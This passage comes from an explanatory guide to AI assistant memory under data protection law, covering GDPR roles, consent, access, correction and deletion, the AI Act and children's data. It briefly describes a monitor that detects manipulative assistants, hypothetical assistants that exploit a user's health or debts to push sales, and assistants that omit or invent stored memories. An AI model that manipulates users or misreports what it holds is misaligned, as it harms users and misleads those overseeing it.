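The warden also made people somewhat too cautious. Users with honest assistants made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often when the warden was present. In the hiring task, it sometimes misclassified an ordinary discussion of two candidates as an attempt to steer the user.

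In Mira's app, a warden might detect that the assistant keeps mentioning her diabetes. It would need the full search results to detect that the app had left out a cheaper hotel. It would also need to read her conversation, so if another company ran the warden, that company would receive her health information. The developer should test the warden on honest recommendations too, because one that warned against every expensive hotel could lead Mira to reject a room she needs.

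## Asking consent and answering requests to see, correct or delete

Mira may want to stop the travel app from saving her diet, or to find out what it has already saved. If she is in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her rights to do both. The law, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU.

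### Who is answerable

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Processing includes storing, retrieving and deleting. The travel company is the controller of Mira's memories because it decided that the assistant should remember her, what it should save and for how long. The model provider is a processor because it stores her conversations and extracts memories on the company's instructions. Mira should therefore send her request to the travel company, even if the provider stores all the text. Article 28 requires their contract to oblige the provider to help the company with such requests.

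A provider that uses the same data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal basis and must answer Mira's requests itself.

| What happens to Mira's messages | Who decides the purpose | Provider's likely role |
|---|---|---|
| The provider stores a conversation so that the assistant can continue it | Travel company | Processor |
| A memory service extracts her preferences for later trips | Travel company | Processor |
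| The provider trains its own models on her messages | Provider | Controller |
| The provider checks her messages for breaches of its own rules | Provider, at least in part | Open to argument |
| Mira uses ChatGPT directly | OpenAI | Controller |

Misuse monitoring is hard to classify as the work of a processor or a controller. A contract may describe it as part of keeping the service secure, which is a processor's job. But the provider chooses what to look for, how long to keep the logs and whether to suspend an account, and those look like a controller's decisions. The developer should check which role the contract gives the provider and explain it in the app's privacy notice. If the two companies set the purposes together, they are joint controllers, and Mira can take her request to either.

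Companies that deploy an assistant remain responsible for its data processing even if the assistant itself chooses what to save. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, addresses this in *Agentic artificial intelligence*. It treats an agent as a technical means of processing, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. The law firm Freshfields notes that the controller has to work out the role of every outside service in the chain. A company that supplies a complete agent will usually be a processor. However, Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* explains that data may pass from one controller to another when an agent consults another organisation's register. A hotel that receives Mira's booking is likewise a controller of its own guest records, so she would have to ask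 it separately to delete them.

### When a memory counts as sensitive

Personal data means any information relating to someone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. If the memory store lists Mira only as `user12`, what it holds about her is still personal data, because the travel company can link that label to her account.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data unless one of ten exceptions applies. These categories include data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, data revealing ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, and biometric data that identifies someone. For a travel app, the realistic exception is the user's explicit consent to a specified purpose.

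"User has diabetes" is plainly health data. "User wants sugar-free meals" is less clear, since many healthy people avoid sugar, but the EU's Court of Justice has read Article 9's categories broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner fell under Article 9 because it could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 it treated customers' orders for non-prescription medicines as health data. It has also held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A false memory that Mira attends the Northgate Clinic for diabetes treatment could therefore be health data, even though she never said it.

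Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* describes a draft amendment that would have narrowed protection to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait, so visits to a health clinic would have lost their protection. According to Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification GDPR and ePrivacy*, the final proposal dropped this change. A developer should still treat the hotel search near the clinic as sensitive, particularly if the app draws conclusions from it.

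A provider's terms can further restrict the use of health data. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells healthcare customers not to enter patients' health information when they use its newer memory system, because OpenAI's contract for handling such data under US health privacy law doesn't cover that system.

### When remembering needs consent

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. Three of them could support a memory feature:

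- **Contract** covers what the company needs to do to provide the service. The app needs the date of Mira's stay to book her hotel. It would struggle to argue that it needs to remember her favourite seat for next year.
- **Legitimate interests** cover a reasonable aim of the company's, unless the user's interests outweigh it. Remembering the seat might qualify, and Mira could object.
- **Consent** covers whatever specific purpose the user has agreed to.

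An app can therefore remember some ordinary preferences without asking. For health data, it needs an Article 9 exception as well as an Article 6 ground. This applies as soon as Mira mentions her diabetes, even before the app saves anything to memory, so the app should ask for her explicit consent then. It can often avoid having to ask for consent by asking which foods she wants without asking why.

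Permission for one purpose doesn't automatically extend to another. If the company wants to reuse data without new consent, Article 6 requires it to consider the link between the old and new purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is and how the reuse could affect the person. All four factors would count against using Mira's diet to choose advertisements.

Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the user must show it by a statement or a clear action. The company must be able to prove that it obtained consent. It can't hide the request in its general terms, and it must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Consent might not count as freely given if users can't use the app unless they provide data that the service doesn't need.

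For Mira, the app could display this before saving anything:

> Save "User wants sugar-free meals" for future trips? This may reveal something about your health. We'll use it only to choose meals and hotels, and delete it after 12 months. Google stores it for us. You can remove it at any time in Settings.

The two buttons, "Save" and "Don't save", should be equally prominent, and she should be able to continue booking whichever she chooses. The app should record the wording, her choice and the time. If she taps "Save", she has agreed to let the app store that sentence, but not her diagnosis.

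### Whether memory can be on by default

A company can make a reasonable case for switching memory on by default. If it relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, it doesn't need consent. Many people expect an assistant to remember a seat preference, and a clear notice with an off switch lets others refuse. Having memory on by default also spares people constant requests for permission.

The case against turning memory on by default is stronger where the company needs consent. The GDPR's introductory text rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes as consent, and the Court of Justice confirmed in 2019 that a pre-ticked box for cookies was not valid consent. A user who has never opened the memory settings has done even less to agree than one who leaves a box ticked. Under Article 25, a company should also process by default only the data necessary for each purpose.

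Consent has to be specific to a purpose. Mira chose to type the word "diabetes" to get a meal that day, so even if typing it seems like an affirmative act, it doesn't authorise the company to keep a health record for later trips. If she had written "Remember that I'm diabetic whenever you book for me", the company would have a better argument, though it would still need to tell her where the information goes and how long it keeps it.

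Memory that is on by default therefore can't count as consent, but it may be lawful without consent for a short list of ordinary preferences. Health information is difficult to keep out of that list. Given what ChatGPT saved in Dash and colleagues' study, a developer who turns on free extraction by default will probably collect data that needs explicit consent without getting it. Turning on only a few fixed topics, and asking before saving anything about health, carries much less legal risk.

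### How quickly a company must answer

A company normally has one month to act on a request. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the company has received many requests, but it must explain the delay within the first month. It can't charge unless a request is clearly unfounded or excessive.

The company can ask for proof of identity when it has reasonable doubts about who is making the request. This matters for memories because an impostor who received Mira's file would get a ready-made summary of her life. Asking her to sign in again is usually better than asking for a passport scan, which would give the company more data to protect, though signing in proves less on a shared account.

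### Access, including what the app inferred

Article 15 entitles Mira to a copy of her personal data. The company must also explain why it uses the data, who has received it, how long it expects to keep it and, if the data didn't come from her, where it came from. The copy should include saved memories, profile fields, earlier versions that the company can still read, and whatever its processors store for it, as well as her chats.

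It should also include inferences, since personal data covers any information relating to her, whoever produced it. Loomba and Leong point out that the California Consumer Privacy Act also treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see them.

A company should answer a request to see stored data by exporting the records directly from its databases, because an assistant asked to list what it remembers may omit entries or invent them. A memory page like ChatGPT's may also be incomplete, since the FORGETMENOT audit found that assistants could recall more than their pages showed. OpenAI says ChatGPT can also show the sources behind an answer, though not necessarily all of them. These features are useful for everyday checks, but they don't provide the full copy that Article 15 requires.

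Mira's copy of her data mustn't harm other people's rights. If her profile mentions her brother's peanut allergy, the company may have to remove that before sending her the copy.

The people Mira mentions have rights too. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so she can tell an assistant about her mother's multiple sclerosis without breaking the law, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that stores this information. Article 14 generally requires a company to inform people within a month when it obtains their data from someone else. This doesn't apply if informing them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, which may be the case when the company knows only that a user has a mother. The company can avoid the problem by not storing the mother's illness.

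### Correction

Under Article 16, Mira can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. If her doctor withdraws the diagnosis, the company should correct the memory. But her old message, "I have diabetes", is an accurate record of what she wrote, and rewriting it would falsify the conversation. It would be better to attach a note to the message, or delete it if she asks.

A correction can be undone if a background process rereads past conversations, extracts the diabetes error again and treats it as new. The developer can prevent this by marking the original message as superseded and excluding it from extraction. They also need to check other copies, such as chat summaries and cached profiles, for the error.

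If the company disputes what Mira says, she can ask it to restrict the data while it checks. It can keep the memory in the meantime, but the assistant shouldn't use it. An app needs some way to do this, such as a "restricted" label and a retrieval system that always excludes memories with that label. Hiding a memory doesn't correct it. In ChatGPT, for example, "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a piece of information but leaves the source unchanged.

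### Deleting a chat and deleting a memory

Mira can demand that the company delete her data under Article 17 if, for example, the company no longer needs the data, she withdraws the consent it relied on, or it never had a legal ground to use the data. The company can refuse if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for legal claims. A court can also order a provider to preserve chats that users have deleted, as happened in OpenAI's dispute with The New York Times.

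California's right is narrower in that it covers information a business collected from the consumer, so a business might argue that the right doesn't extend to its own conclusions about the consumer.

Deletion goes wrong most often because an app stores the same fact in several places. The table uses ChatGPT as an example because OpenAI explains the effect of each control. It draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* and memory guide.

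| What the user does | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a chat | The chat, at once from view and within 30 days from OpenAI's systems | A saved memory made from the chat; files saved separately |
| Delete a saved memory | The memory | The original chat; a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days |
| Choose "Don't mention this again" | Nothing | The information and its source |
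| Turn off Memory | Nothing from past chats | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns Memory on again |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Information remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats; saved memories |
| Archive a chat | Nothing | The whole chat |
| Disconnect an app such as Gmail | ChatGPT's future access to the app | Chats that already used the app's content |

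OpenAI tells users who want to remove a remembered fact completely to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check archived chats, files and connected apps. A user who deletes only the chat may reasonably believe the fact is gone, but the saved memory can still affect answers for years.

Users can't control every copy of their data. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat longer for legal or security reasons, or if it has already removed the details linking the chat to the account. On personal accounts, it may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off. Deleting a memory later doesn't retrain a model already trained on it. Even with Memory off, OpenAI may use past context for limited safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations.

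### Moving memories to another service

Article 20 lets people take their data to another service, but it covers less than the right of access. It applies only to data the person provided, and only if the company relies on consent or a contract. Under EU regulators' guidance, "provided" data includes data recorded as someone uses a service, but not inferences. Mira could take her seat preference with her, but the company could leave out its inference that she is sensitive to price. She could still see that inference by making an access request.

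A written memory often falls between the two. "User wants sugar-free meals" is a model's paraphrase of something Mira said, so including it is sensible. The file must be in a structured, commonly used format that software can read, which rules out a set of screenshots.

The move can fail even with a complete file, because the new service doesn't have to accept it and there is no standard format yet. Memories may also lose the details needed to use them safely. If the file omits dates, the new assistant might think Mira still needs a hotel near the clinic. If it omits purposes, a meal preference collected for travel could appear in a work email. Exports should therefore include each memory's date, source, purpose and expiry. The new service should treat the file as untrusted, since it may contain a planted memory, and let Mira choose what to import.

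### Mira's deletion request, step by step

Suppose the travel app uses the paid tier of Google's Interactions API and keeps memories in Memory Bank, both with their default retention settings. Mira's three sessions took place on 1 April (6 turns), 20 April (5 turns) and 4 May (4 turns). On 10 May she writes, "Delete everything you know about my health."

The law requires the company to act without undue delay, and by 10 June at the latest. It can't wait for the stored turns to expire after 55 days, because those from the second and third sessions would still be there on 10 June.

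| Copy | When it would expire on its own | What the company does on 10 May | Last day the old text is readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session at Google | 26 May | Deletes 6 interactions | 10 May |
| Second session at Google | 14 June | Deletes 5 interactions | 10 May |
| Third session at Google | 28 June | Deletes 4 interactions | 10 May |
| Memory of her diabetes | Never, unless the developer set an expiry | Deletes the memory | 10 May |
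| Earlier versions of that memory | 1 April next year | Nothing further | 12 May |
| Google's misuse logs | 26 May to 28 June | Can't delete them | 28 June |
| The company's own database | Depends on its schedule | Deletes the messages | 10 May |
| The company's backups, kept for 35 days | 14 June | Blocks their use | 14 June |

The company should work in an order that stops deleted data from coming back.

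1. **Stop new memories.** The app pauses memory generation for Mira and cancels any waiting jobs. Otherwise a job from the 4 May session could recreate a memory minutes after the company deletes it.
2. **Delete the memories.** The company lists everything in her scope, including memories of the clinic. It shouldn't just edit out the diabetes, because the old text would then stay in a revision for another 326 days. Until the revisions of a deleted memory become unreadable, Google Cloud also allows the developer to restore it, so the company should make sure nobody does so by mistake. If Mira wants to keep the meal preference, the app can create a new memory for it, with her consent.
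3. **Delete the stored turns.** Each turn is a separate interaction with its own identifier, so the company needs all 15. If it saved only the last one from each session, it would have to find the other 12 in Google's console.
4. **Delete the company's copies.** Mira's words may be in its database, error logs, analytics, support tickets and test data. The list that links her account to the interaction identifiers should go last, because the company needs it for step 3.
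5. **Tell the recipients.** Article 19 requires the company to pass the request on to anyone who received the data, such as a hotel that was told about her diet, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.
6. **Check the result.** A request for each deleted interaction should return an error. In a new session, the assistant should suggest restaurants without assuming anything about sugar. On 13 May, the company should confirm that the old revisions have gone.

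The booking for 14 May can stay, because the company needs it to provide the room and may have to keep the invoice for tax. The record should contain the hotel and the date but not mention diabetes or the clinic.

The backups last four days beyond the one-month limit. The UK's regulator accepts that backups may take time to expire if the company is open about it and doesn't use them for anything else. The company needs a short list of completed deletions so that it can repeat them if it restores a backup. The misuse logs last longer than the backups, and any flagged prompts from Memory Bank's own model calls may too. The reply to Mira should list what the company deleted, what remains, who holds it and when it should disappear.

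Typing "forget my diabetes" into the chat would be a poor substitute for this process, because Memory Bank might update the memory rather than delete it, and the message would become another stored turn containing the word "diabetes".

A request to forget only one conversation is harder, because the company has to find the memories that came from it. Google Cloud lets developers label each revision with the source of its data. If the app used session identifiers as labels, it could search for every memory that the 20 April session created or changed. When a memory combines two sessions, it is safest to delete it and generate a new one from the session Mira wants to keep. apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* reports that the AEPD considers this kind of tracing necessary for answering requests, including tracing through prompts and intermediate records that contain personal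 data.

### Rules on manipulation and companion chatbots

Data protection law governs what an app may store about Mira. Other laws restrict how it may use that knowledge to influence her. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These aim to distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision.
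- The person makes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

If the assistant used Mira's diabetes to worry her into paying $60 more for the Marlowe, that might meet the first three conditions, but $60 probably isn't significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, but only where significant harm is likely. An assistant that remembered a user's debts and used them to sell that user a loan they couldn't afford would come much closer to breaking this ban. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

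In June 2026, the European Parliament approved changes to simplify the AI Act. The changes keep its main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Ordinary consumer law may matter more to Mira, since it bans traders from hiding payments for a higher place in search results, whether or not anyone can prove significant harm.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions, which memory makes easier. It exempts bots used only for customer service, so Mira's travel assistant probably falls outside it. A companion app has to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was human. It also needs a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. Someone harmed by a violation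 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law gives users no right to see or delete memories, so they rely on California's privacy law for that.

### Children's data

| Law | Who it protects | Main duties for a memory feature |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 8 | Children under 16, or a lower national age limit of at least 13 | If the app relies on consent, obtain it from a parent and make reasonable efforts to verify it |
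| US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) | Children under 13 | Obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting data; let parents review and delete it; don't keep it indefinitely |
| California's SB 243 | Users the operator knows are under 18 | Say that the chatbot is AI; remind them at least every three hours to take a break; take steps to prevent sexually explicit content |

The GDPR still protects children when a company relies on a legal ground other than consent. A company that relies on legitimate interests must give particular weight to children's interests, and it has to explain its data use in language they can understand. Article 17 also gives people a right to have data deleted if an online service collected it from them as children.

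Memory can undermine an app's claim not to know that a user is a child. COPPA applies to services aimed at children and to others that have actual knowledge of a child's age. If a general travel app stores "User is 11 and loves theme parks", that sentence could be evidence of such knowledge. The app should then stop saving memories for that account and start its procedure for children, rather than delete the age and carry on.

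Family accounts need the same care, because a parent's consent to being remembered doesn't cover a child who borrows the phone. OpenAI lets a parent or guardian manage the memory settings that parental controls support on a teenager's linked ChatGPT account. A developer could go further and keep memory off for all minors, since remembering a seat preference has little benefit.

### Changes to the GDPR under negotiation

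The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. Final negotiations can't begin until Parliament has its own position, and its political groups still disagreed widely, according to a report from earlier that month (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). The rules described above therefore remained in force as of late October 2026.

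Two of the Commission's proposals could affect memory. The first would allow special category data to be used in developing and operating AI systems, under certain conditions. A company might argue that remembering a user's illness is part of operating its assistant. The second would make it easier to refuse access requests from people who abuse their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities want the scope of the first proposal clarified and refusals under the second tied to abusive intention. Without that limit, a company might refuse a user who wanted to see their stored memories to use them in a lawsuit.

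### A checklist for an auditor

An auditor should create a test account, give it a few distinctive invented facts, and ask for evidence on each point.

| Check | What the auditor should find |
|---|---|
| Roles | A list of every company that receives user data, with its role and contract |
| Legal ground | A recorded ground for each type of memory, and an Article 9 exception for any health data |
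| Consent | The exact wording shown, the user's action and the time; the app still works after a refusal |
| Withdrawal | It takes no more steps than giving consent, and the app deletes memories that depended on it |
| New purposes | The app doesn't use memories for advertising or training without a separate assessment |
| Access | The file contains the invented facts, any inferences from them, and their sources |
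| Correction | The old fact doesn't return after the next round of memory generation |
| Restriction | A disputed memory stays stored, but the assistant doesn't use it |
| Deleting a chat | Memories made from the chat also go, or the app clearly offers to delete them |
| Full deletion | No invented fact remains in the memory store, stored turns, logs or test data, apart from copies the company has listed with end dates |
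| Backups | After a test restore, the company repeats earlier deletions |
| Portability | Other software can open the file, and each memory has a date and purpose |
| Other people | The app doesn't save an illness that the test user attributes to a relative |
| Children | When the test user gives an age of 11, the app stops saving memories and starts its procedure for children |
| Deadlines | Dated records show replies within one month, or a notice of extension sent within that month |
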